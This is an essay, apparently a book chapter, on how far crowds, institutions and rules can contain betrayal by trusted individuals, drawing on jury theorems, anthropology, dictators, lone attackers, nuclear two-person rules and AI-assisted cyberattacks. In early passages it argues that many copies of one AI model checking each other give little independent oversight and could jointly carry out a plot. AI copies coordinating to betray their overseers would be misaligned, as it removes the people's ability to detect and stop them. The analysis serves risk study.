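The margin of the vote also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone counts the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the count is eight to six, the chance is only 84.5%. A community that divides narrowly over whether its treasurer is a thief should be much less confident than its size suggests.

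The theorem depends on independence, since errors cancel out only if different people make different ones. Among n independent voters, the number who are right has variance np(1 − p). If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this to find the number of independent voters whose average would vary just as much:

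effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred judges count as about nine independent ones, and a million count as about ten. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives a majority vote of the million a roughly 92% chance of being right, while the original theorem would make a correct verdict practically certain.

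Human crowds have this problem too, because people read the same newspapers, went to the same schools and copy one another. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies one cause, opinion leaders whose followers tend to vote the same way. A million citizens who learn about their president from one television channel may have only a few independent opinions, and whoever controls the channel can mislead nearly all of them at once. If that makes each person right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 45% of the time is right only about 16% of the time.

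Copies of one AI model may be more alike than people are, because they share their training as well as their sources of information. Even different models can make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. A company that asks a thousand copies of a model to check the work of another copy may therefore get little more than one opinion.

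The effective number is a rough guide. *Unanimously Bullish* points out that the correlation between pairs of voters doesn't determine a majority's accuracy, even with only three voters, because the chance that all three are right can still vary. The theorem also covers only a choice between two answers, such as whether an invoice is genuine. It doesn't show that a crowd can think of a plan as good as a cleverer opponent's.

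A majority-vote model can also understate what a crowd can do, because one person with proof may be enough to expose a thief. If each of the bookkeeper's 39 colleagues independently has a 5% chance of spotting a false supplier, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. If they all rely only on the same audit report, and it has a 5% chance of catching the false supplier, the chance stays at 5%.

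### How the limit can fail

Correlation makes a betrayal harder to contain and can make it easier to carry out. A million copies with correlated errors may judge no better than ten independent people, but they can still do a million copies' worth of work. If they carry out a plot together, they have the advantage that large numbers bring under the square law, without the waverers who would spoil a human conspiracy of that size. If they shared a disposition to refuse, they would all refuse, so a great deal depends on which disposition the copies have.

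The limit on individual power thus depends on how many people can oppose a betrayer, how independent they are, and whether they can punish him. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. No one can oppose a pilot alone in a locked cockpit during the few minutes that matter, however honest and independent the passengers are. A dictator's subjects may outnumber him by millions and be able to remove him, but all believe the same false story about him. The employees of a bank may each work out separately that the chairman has robbed it, but be unable to punish him because he has already moved with the money to a country that won't extradite him.

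## How human groups have restrained powerful individuals

Lanchester's arithmetic favours a crowd over one strong man, but only if the crowd acts. Anthropologists have evidence from small societies with no police, courts or prisons on whether crowds do act. Christopher Boehm collected much of it in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (*Current Anthropology*, 1993). He wanted to know why people in communities of a few dozen to a few hundred live more or less as political equals, although African apes and human kingdoms have marked dominance hierarchies.

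Boehm argued that followers keep their leaders weak on purpose. He called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. Earlier anthropologists had mostly attributed equality among hunters to their circumstances. For instance, hunters who keep moving camp can't accumulate much wealth, so nobody gets far ahead of the others.

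### Keeping leaders in their place

In 1981 and 1982 Boehm worked through published accounts of hundreds of egalitarian societies. He explains in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that good descriptions of followers restraining a leader were too scarce for the usual sampling methods, so he used any source that had one. He also looked for small societies that one man did dominate, as a check on himself. This method can show that a practice occurs in unrelated societies on several continents, but not how common it is, because a society's chance of inclusion depended on what its ethnographer happened to write down. Killings are especially hard to count, because a band might kill a bully once in thirty years and an anthropologist who stays for two will probably miss it.

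The sanctions range from criticism and ridicule, through disobedience and desertion, to deposing a leader or killing him. Sometimes disobedience is enough. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, an Inuit group in the Canadian Arctic, where her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, led the church services in a band of fewer than thirty people. His neighbours admired him for never losing his temper but also feared him, because they thought such a man could kill if he ever did. At some services he told the congregation to stand. At first they stood, but more and more of them ignored him, and he gave up once most did. Standing in church takes little effort, and Boehm thinks people cared about where such orders might lead.

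In the foraging bands Boehm describes, people choose leaders for proven skill, generosity and an even temper, and then watch them closely, because a respected man has influence to abuse. A long record doesn't end suspicion in these bands, contrary to what the Anonymus Iamblichi thought. Choosing a leader is also difficult because the most forceful hunter may be the best person to lead but may also be the most likely to start giving orders.

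When milder measures fail, a community may kill. In South America, people killed a Yaruro chief for making his own deals with outsiders, the closest of Boehm's examples to a betrayal of entrusted power. !Kung communities in the Kalahari sometimes executed extremely aggressive men, and Inuit groups killed repeat murderers. The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to another group's vengeance party. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one person can act alone because he can kill by stealth at little risk to himself, much as Hobbes supposed.

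Boehm adds that a whole community can easily kill a bully if he has no bodyguards or loyal police force. In societies with blood feuds, even relatives make him harder to contain because they may avenge him, though his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

Several anthropologists criticised Boehm's 1993 paper, and the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" proved controversial. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten preferred "counter-dominance", meaning that individuals resist being bossed about. The difference matters because Lanchester's square law gives a crowd an advantage only if its members act together. Boehm continued to describe the whole community as a coalition that watches individuals and will use force if it must. The Utku congregation fits either description, since people stopped standing, a few at a time, until most had stopped. The killings can also range from a Hadza hunter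 acting alone to a !Kung execution involving the community.

This kind of restraint protects mainly the people who can take part in it. Inuttiaq's neighbours would not stand up when he told them to, but he could give orders to his wife and younger male relatives. The band considered those orders none of its business. Boehm finds the same division in many foraging societies. Household heads, usually men, guard their independence from one another, while authority within the family develops much more freely.

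Groups also make mistakes about whom to restrain. When visiting sportsmen ruined one of the two canoes belonging to the Utku, an Inuit band, and asked to borrow the other, the anthropologist Jean Briggs angrily told them how much the band depended on it. The Utku thought only that she could not control her temper and had tried to speak for everyone, and they avoided her for months. They relented after someone explained that she had been angry on their behalf. Ostracism allowed them to change their minds, whereas an execution would not have.

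### Did killing bullies change human character?

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks such killings changed human nature. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, he builds on Boehm's idea that moral feelings evolved because groups became efficient at executing antisocial members. Men who used violence for their own ends and didn't care what others thought risked death, and over many generations they left fewer descendants. The P2P Foundation's *Self-Domestication Syndrome* quotes Wrangham's conclusion that execution was ultimately the only way to stop such a man from becoming a tyrant.

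Wrangham draws part of his evidence from domesticated animals. When Soviet researchers bred silver foxes for tameness, both the bodies and the behaviour of the foxes changed within a few generations, and other domesticated species show similar changes. Modern humans have smaller teeth than their ancestors and smaller physical differences between the sexes, which he takes as signs that humans domesticated themselves.

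In his review *Group Selection in Every Way Except Using the Words*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson argues that Wrangham relies on group selection without naming it. Group selection means that a trait spreads because groups whose members have it do better than other groups. Wilson's objection is about how evolution worked, and the killings could have happened whether or not he is right. Times Higher Education's review of *The Goodness Paradox*, Wrangham's book on the subject, questions whether execution made us human, since language, art, music and religion are also candidates. Fossils can show that teeth became smaller, but not that a coalition had killed the men with large ones. Calmer men might also have left more children for other reasons, such as women preferring them.

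If Wrangham is right, limited individual power helped to produce good character. People today would be less violent partly because their ancestors killed men who could not defend themselves against a group. But on his account, selection reduced *reactive* aggression, the hot-tempered kind, while people became better at planning violence together, as executions required. This history would have removed many men who lashed out at their neighbours, but perhaps few who could wait years for a position of trust before stealing.

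### Why a ruler needs helpers

If groups can restrain bullies, we need to explain why kings exist. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft described human political history as a U-shaped curve, with strong hierarchy among the apes, a long period of equality among foragers, and steep hierarchy again after people began to farm. Boehm argues that human nature needn't have changed between the last two stages, because people have always been inclined both to dominate and to resist domination. One likely cause of the return to hierarchy is that farmers store food, so a man who controls a large store can feed bodyguards, which a foraging bully didn't have.

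A ruler protected by guards still depends on them. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many, since the governed always have force on their side and rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

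Hume also argued that fear cannot be the foundation of a tyrant's power. One man's bodily force "can reach but a small way", so if only fear held his followers, nobody would have reason to fear him. The rest of his power depends on what people think, or on what they presume *others* think. Those presumptions may keep a ruler in power for a long time. Suppose each of a hundred guards hates him and would refuse an order if thirty others did. If none of them expects thirty refusals, they all obey.

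In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, first printed in 1576, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant relies on a few men, rather than on weapons, for protection. Four to six men share in his cruelties and plunder, and six hundred others profit under them. The tyrant therefore has to win over only those few men, who keep the rest of the nation obedient. The plotters in the accomplice calculation had to find every helper themselves, but someone who takes over a working government inherits most of the helpers he needs.

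According to his translator Harry Kurz, La Boétie assumed that real power always lies with the people, who can free themselves without violence by an act of will. This works if enough people stop obeying at once, but the first official who stops alone faces the other 599. Still, a ruler's helpers are also dangerous to him. La Boétie remarks that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with the help of their guards.

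Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors, describes what a ruler must provide in return for this support. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a military dictatorship, the coalition may be a few hundred officers, whom the ruler can reward with money and privileges. A democratic leader needs the support of millions of voters, too many to reward so generously one by one, so roads and honest courts are a cheaper way to keep it.

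A small coalition may cost a ruler little, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that the state has $100 million to spend, the selectorate has 100,000 members, and the ruler needs the support of 1,000 of them. A rival could promise to divide the whole sum among 1,000 supporters, giving each $100,000. But after winning, he could choose any 1,000 members of the selectorate, so each of the ruler's current supporters would have only about a 1% chance of being included, and the promise would be worth about $1,000 to them. The ruler can keep his coalition by paying each member slightly more than that, about $1 million in total, and spend the other $99 million as he likes. If he needed 50,000 supporters, keeping them would cost about $50 million by the same reasoning.

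On this theory, supporters can restrain a ruler when he needs the backing of a large share of the people who could provide it. A small circle drawn from a large pool has little bargaining power because its members are easy to replace, and soldiers and officials would have even less if AI systems could replace them. The theory leaves out people who support a ruler because they believe in him. Hume included belief in a government's right to power alongside belief that it serves people's interests, and he observed that people are ready to sacrifice their lives and money for such beliefs.

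### How much difference one ruler makes

A ruler with helpers can do far more than one person could alone, but it isn't obvious how much of the result is due to him. Tolstoy thought that famous leaders only lend their names to events that no individual controls. If he was right, the crimes of dictators are weak evidence of what an individual can do.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used economic growth to test Tolstoy's view that leaders have little influence on events. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths was essentially random. Including other changes of leader would have been misleading, since a slump may be the reason a leader lost power. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it, and tested whether the change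 was larger than usual for that country.

Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, so the average change was close to zero, but the changes were larger than chance would explain. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates back five or six years and found nothing unusual. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, enough to make a country more than a fifth richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, but the sample included only 22 of them, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

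Jones and Olken found that autocrats had strong effects on economic growth where there were no political parties, but found no effect where parties existed. Leaders also mattered much more where there was no legislature. But in the poorest countries they found no effect on average, though many had autocratic rulers. They speculate that states there may be too weak for a leader to influence much. If so, an autocrat can do the most harm when nobody can block his orders and a competent administration carries them out.

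Growth is an imperfect measure of betrayal, since a ruler may murder thousands of people while the economy expands. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in civil and foreign wars after leaders died. They found no change, but wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths could easily be too small to show an effect.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Twentieth-century dictators are the hardest cases for the claim that human betrayal is survivable. Hitler's government murdered about six million Jews and started a war in Europe that killed tens of millions. Stalin's forced collectivisation of farming led to a famine that killed millions, and his police shot hundreds of thousands more in 1937 and 1938. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward range from about 15 million to more than 40 million.

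Other people, some of whom had been warned, helped these men into power. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 on the advice of conservative politicians who expected to control him. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922. Within a year, Lenin had dictated notes warning that Stalin had concentrated enormous power in his hands and recommending his removal, but the party's leaders kept him in the post. Inuttiaq's neighbours, by contrast, acted early, when the only issue was standing up in church.

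One can reply that none of the three acted alone. Hitler could not have conquered territory without followers, and to kill six million people he needed police to arrest them, railway staff to transport them and guards to run the camps. Hart's definition of approximate equality allows for domination with other people's cooperation, so these cases are consistent with the premise that one person *without helpers* cannot defeat everyone else.

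But the reply doesn't defend the next step of the argument, that others can usually contain a trusted person who turns traitor, because people in high positions already have helpers and can use their office to recruit more. Limiting the claim to people acting alone would narrow it considerably. It would still apply to most embezzlers and to the lone assassin, but not to the dictators who have done the most harm.

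The need for helpers still gives some protection, because large crimes take time to organise and are hard to hide. In August 1941, after Bishop Galen of Münster publicly denounced the murder of disabled patients, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing programme that had killed about 70,000 of them. But doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation, and some of the programme's staff later ran death camps in occupied Poland. Protest made it harder to kill openly, but enough people were still willing to do it.

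Fear and the threat of replacement can also weaken the protection that comes from officials' ability to refuse orders. Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police shot, and each time another man took over. An official who knows he is replaceable may reasonably think that refusing would get him killed and save nobody. If enough officials had refused together, they might have stopped the terror, but they had no way to organize this because they could not safely discuss it.

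Foreign armies stopped Hitler after he had been in power for twelve years. This was barely containment, since it came too late for his victims, but the armies could stop him because he did not control the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain. The evidence from dictators therefore supports a weaker claim than the original one. A single person can do enormous harm through an obedient state, but the rest of the world has survived because no ruler's helpers have ever controlled all of it.

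### When the ruler dies

Stalin and Mao held power until they died, in 1953 and 1976. Death is an unusual limit on power because it doesn't depend on anyone else's courage or on people trusting one another enough to act. Within about a month of Stalin's death, successors who had served him for years announced an amnesty covering more than a million prisoners and dropped the case against a group of doctors his government had accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders.

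Economic policy can change as sharply. Jones and Olken report that China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year during his eleven years in power. After he died, his successor moved towards free markets, multi-party democracy and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. Jones and Olken chose these as dramatic examples, and in many of their 57 cases growth did not appear to change.

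People sometimes kill a leader who would otherwise have ruled longer. Of the 1,108 national leaders in Jones and Olken's full data, assassins killed 28 in office and another 21 died in coups, or about one leader in 23. Most leaders could therefore be fairly confident of avoiding a violent death in office, unlike the emperors La Boétie had in mind.

A ruler's death changes little if the next ruler is similar and the same helpers obey him. When Kim Il-sung of North Korea died in 1994, power passed to his son, and in 2011 to his grandson. A ruler can also live a long time. Mao ruled China for 27 years, about fifteen of them after the Great Leap Forward famine ended.

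## The worst harms done by one person acting alone

Dictators need thousands of people to obey them, so a person who betrays others alone is a fairer test of the claim that society can contain a traitor. The hardest cases for that claim are those in which such a person killed many people before anyone could respond.

### A pilot alone in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit while the plane was cruising. His co-pilot kept him locked out and put the aircraft into a descent. Less than eleven minutes later it hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot did not answer repeated calls from civil and military controllers or respond when someone struck the cockpit door violently.

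The other people on board outnumbered the co-pilot by 149 to one, but the cockpit door kept them from stopping him. Airlines had fitted reinforced doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. A team of American aviation experts considered the safety risks of such doors at the time and thought them small compared with the danger of intruders. A barrier meant for outsiders thus gave an insider more power. Nobody stopped the co-pilot, and the harm went no further because he controlled only one aircraft.

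He had passed a demanding selection. In 2008, the year he first received his medical certificate, Lufthansa's flight school accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants. He then had severe depression until July 2009, and from that year his certificate would lapse if the depression returned. Symptoms appeared again in December 2014, and two weeks before the crash a doctor recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities, so his record stayed clean. BEA thinks he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had psychotic symptoms, so "betrayal" may overstate his responsibility, though this did not reduce the danger to his passengers.

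The BEA found twelve earlier cases since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately crashed an aircraft, may have done so, or had a mental disturbance that affected the flight. Five of them show how much other people affected the outcome.

| Flight | Deaths | What other people on board did |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | 24 | The co-pilot pulled on the controls but could not overcome the captain |
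| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | The co-pilot was in the cockpit but could not counter the captain |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | 217 | The captain came back and tried to regain control from the relief co-pilot |
| JetBlue, 2012 | 0 | Passengers restrained a disturbed captain after he left the cockpit, and the co-pilot landed with an off-duty captain's help |
| LAM Mozambique Airlines, 2013 | 33 | Someone knocked and called at the cockpit door but could not get in |

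More people died on the EgyptAir flight than on the Germanwings flight, though investigators could not establish why the EgyptAir relief co-pilot acted as he did. In three of these cases a second pilot was present for at least part of the struggle and still failed to stop his colleague, because a few seconds at the controls can be enough to cause a crash. Passengers were able to stop the JetBlue captain because he had walked out into the cabin and could not get back into the cockpit. He was also incoherent rather than set on a plan, which made him easier to stop.

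The LAM crash happened sixteen months before the Germanwings crash and in much the same way, with one pilot alone behind a locked cockpit door. Limited harm gives people a chance to learn from it, but many airlines did not learn until a second aircraft had crashed.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, sent the letters alone.

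Ivins's post would have given him nearly everything he needed. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he had created and maintained, and he had the necessary skills and equipment. An outsider would have had to acquire the spores, skills and equipment without attracting attention.

Other people limited the damage without knowing who had caused it. About 10,000 people at risk of infection took antibiotics. The postal service closed two contaminated sorting centres, one of them until 2005. The mailings stopped after October, although nobody had caught the sender.

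Finding him took much longer. The investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects and spent over 600,000 working hours on the case. They came to suspect Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute, and cleared him only after genetic tests pointed to a flask he had never had access to. Prosecutors believed that Ivins took steps to stay ahead of the investigation and tried to shift the blame to colleagues. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. If the prosecutors were right, one man outwitted a large, well-funded team for years but only delayed being identified.

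No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that he had denied involvement and that his family and some of his friends insisted he was innocent. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If Ivins was innocent, no one has identified the real sender in 25 years.

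### An attacker without a position of trust

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then attacked a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The 22 July Commission (2012), which examined the attacks for the Norwegian government, reported that 77 people died, "all because of one man". KAZU (2012), a California radio station, reported that eight died in the bombing and 69 on the island, most of them teenagers.

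Breivik held no position of authority that he could misuse, so he posed as a police officer, wearing a uniform, and the ferry took him across to Utøya. More than three hours passed between the bombing and his arrest, according to TheJournal.ie, and he spent an hour and a quarter of that time shooting people on the island. He surrendered when armed police reached him. The police had enough officers to stop one man, but nearly one person on the island died for every minute they took to arrive.

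The 22 July Commission concluded that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted, and that the police could realistically have acted faster. It also concluded that the security service could have become aware of the attacker beforehand, but found no grounds for saying that the service should have averted the attacks.

Breivik killed far more people than the anthrax letters did, so an attacker doesn't need a position of trust to cause a high death toll, and having one doesn't guarantee it. Such a position mainly makes the attack easier, by giving the attacker a weapon or putting a locked door between him and everyone else. Three famous cases cannot show how often this happens, because they became famous for their unusual tolls.

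The commission also thought that trying to eliminate every risk of terrorism would require a democracy to give up too much, and that Norwegians "have to live with a certain level of risk". That view is reasonable when an attacker can kill 77 people, but it would be much harder to defend if the next one could kill a million.

### How much worse the next case could be

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, examined 10,878 attacks since 1968 that had killed or injured at least one person. They found that the death tolls of the larger attacks, those that killed a dozen people or more, follow a power law. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to

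x^−(α − 1),

where α is about 2.38. An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 24 times as rare, since 10^1.38 is roughly 24. That may sound reassuring, but most familiar quantities thin out much faster. If the heights of Americans followed a power law, they calculate, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the worst case so far is a poor guide to the worst possible. Suppose the record is M deaths and a later attack breaks it. If the same power law continues beyond the record, the expected toll of the new attack is

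M × (α − 1)/(α − 2),

or about 3.6 times the old record. Half of all record-breaking attacks would exceed the old record by at least 65%.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack. Even with those attacks removed from the data, Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007 at 11–35%. The 2007 figures allow a rough check. By the formula, an attack that kills at least 12 people has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of killing at least 2,749, the number who died in New York. In the data, 547 attacks killed at least 12 people, which gives about a 26% chance that at least one would be that deadly.

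The range is wide partly because other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about as well as a power law does but give different estimates for the extremes. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives another reason for caution. In 1864, a forecaster using only historical data would have expected no US president to be assassinated in the next forty years, but Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley all were.

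These statistics include attacks by organised groups, so they don't describe lone attackers specifically. The attacks of 11 September, for example, were carried out by nineteen hijackers with the support of an organisation. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) explains the heavy tail by assuming that the severity of an attack increases with the size of the terrorist cell. If this is right, the worst attacks are deadly because many people cooperated, and attacks by one person should be among the least severe.

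Like helpers, more powerful weapons raise the toll. Clauset and colleagues found that attacks with knives killed or injured 2.4 people on average, attacks with firearms 4.1, and attacks with explosives 18.9. Bombings in which the attacker meant to die averaged 41 casualties, compared with 14 for other bombings. Punishment cannot deter such attackers, and they don't need to plan an escape. The most harm a lone person can do therefore probably depends heavily on what tools he can get and whether he wants to survive.

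### Posts with unusual destructive power

If people can rely on one another's records because no individual can do too much harm, institutions should be less willing to rely on a record alone where one person could. The handling of nuclear weapons mostly fits this prediction. The US armed forces' two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present with a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a missile launch centre, the controls are too far apart for one officer to work them all.

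Suppose each officer has a probability p of 1 in 1,000 of being willing to misuse a weapon. If the two are independent, both are willing with probability p², or one in a million. If their dispositions have a correlation ρ, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the correlation between two officers' willingness to misuse their power is 0.1, the chance that both are willing is about 1 in 10,000. Requiring two officers still makes misuse ten times less likely than trusting one, but two officers with the same training and grievances protect the public much less than two strangers might.

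The armed forces also screen people who work with nuclear weapons for medical, financial and personal problems, and remove those who cause concern. After the anthrax letters, Ivins's institute likewise stopped letting researchers work alone in its high-containment laboratories. Both still required a good record, but managers no longer thought it was enough.

Airlines also adopted a two-person rule, and some later dropped it. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. In 2016 EASA gave airlines more freedom to decide for themselves, and in 2017 Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule. They argued that it did not make flying safer and meant opening the cockpit door more often.

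The evidence for that danger was thin. BEA reports that airlines in many countries had used the procedure long before the crash, and that EASA knew of no incident in which a cabin crew member in the cockpit had caused trouble. The benefit was also uncertain. A flight attendant could open the door for the captain, but trained pilots had already failed to overpower a colleague at the controls. European regulators put more effort into psychological assessment and support for pilots, which reduce the chance of betrayal but not the possible loss. That choice is easier to defend for an aircraft, which can kill a few hundred people, than for a nuclear missile.

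The strongest evidence against the prediction is that the US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. Officers check that the order comes from the president, but no one is assigned to check whether it is wise. Presidents do not go through the screening that missile officers do. Voters choose a president largely on what they know of the candidates' pasts, so this is track-record trust with almost no limit on the possible loss.

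One reason the US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike is speed, since an enemy's missiles could arrive within about half an hour. Another is distrust of military officers. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered the military to use no more atomic bombs without his express authority. Sole authority still keeps the decision away from generals, which protects the public from thousands of officers but not from the president.

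A president still needs other people to carry out a launch order. They may refuse an illegal order, but the armed forces choose them for reliability and train them to act quickly, so any one of them is almost certain to comply. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. In Richard Nixon's last weeks in office, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch, but his instruction suggests that he thought one person's judgment was not a sufficient safeguard.

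No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. If each of those 81 years counts as one trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 3.7%, which is far too high to be reassuring when a strike could kill tens of millions of people. The real risk may be much smaller, but 81 years without a strike is too short a record to show that.

### The vulnerable world argument

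Only a few people hold posts like these. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if technology gave similar power to almost everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a later one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

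Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are too hard for an individual to make. Physicists didn't choose this, and they couldn't have known it before they understood the physics. Bostrom imagines a world in which people could make a comparable bomb at home from common materials. Most people would never want to, but in any large population a few would destroy cities even if they died doing it, like the devils in Hart's argument.

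The danger depends on how many people have access to the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of them independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 0.1% if a thousand people have access and about 63% if a million do, even though people's average character is the same in both cases.

Bostrom concludes that a society facing such a technology would need much stronger powers of prevention, including surveillance close enough to stop individuals in time, and that some dangers would also require effective global government. He does not claim that a black ball certainly exists, and he acknowledges that these remedies could be dangerous too.

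In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government could make tyranny permanent, because no rival states would be left to resist it or to show its subjects a better life. If a world government were set up to stop lone killers, there would be no foreign armies to stop another Hitler.

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, argues that lone fanatics get too much attention and that a small number of powerful states and companies produce most catastrophic risks. The history of dictators supports him on past deaths. It is weaker evidence about the future, because technology has not yet given individuals the power of a state but might.

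The urn analogy also leaves out defence. Scientists have developed antibiotics as well as biological weapons, and antibiotics helped to limit the harm from the anthrax letters. Whether an invention makes one person more dangerous depends on what defences everyone else has by then. Clauset and colleagues found that severe attacks became at most slightly more frequent between the late 1970s and 2006, despite large changes in technology. This is evidence against a steady rise in destructive power, but only weak evidence against a sudden one, which a single black ball could cause.

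### Attackers with AI tools

Cyberattacks are a less speculative test of whether technology is making individuals more dangerous. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. These tools search faster and more thoroughly than a person working without them, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers.

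The rise suggests that a lone attacker needs fewer helpers, though it doesn't measure what one person can do alone, because criminals and state-backed groups both use such tools. Someone who once had to recruit other hackers to search a thousand companies for a weak point can now give the work to software, which won't refuse out of conscience or go to the police unless its makers designed it to.

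The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though later ones may not be. On this evidence, AI had made attackers more productive, but they could still be controlled, and much of the harm came from weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix. The Norwegian commission had found a similar fault in Oslo, where the authorities had adopted the right measures but not carried them out.

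The reassurance may not last. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. When the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The November findings concerned attackers using cheap tools to look for familiar mistakes, so they don't show that good practice would stop someone with a model as capable as those two.

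## Studies of honesty when betrayal would go unpunished

Most people who could attack a company with cheap AI tools never try. Some fear the police and others think it would be wrong, but both groups behave the same way. To separate these motives, researchers have to give people a chance to cheat without being punished. In Plato's story, the ring of Gyges gives a shepherd such a chance, and economists have tested milder versions with lost wallets and dice.

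### Honesty that nobody could enforce

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, told the employee that he had found it in the street and was in a hurry, and left without giving contact details. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

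Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country showed a statistically significant fall. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried a larger sum, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15. The researchers asked 279 academic economists to predict the American results. On average, the economists expected employees to report 69% of the wallets without money and 66% of those holding $94.15. Members of the public expected a steeper fall, from 73% to 55%.

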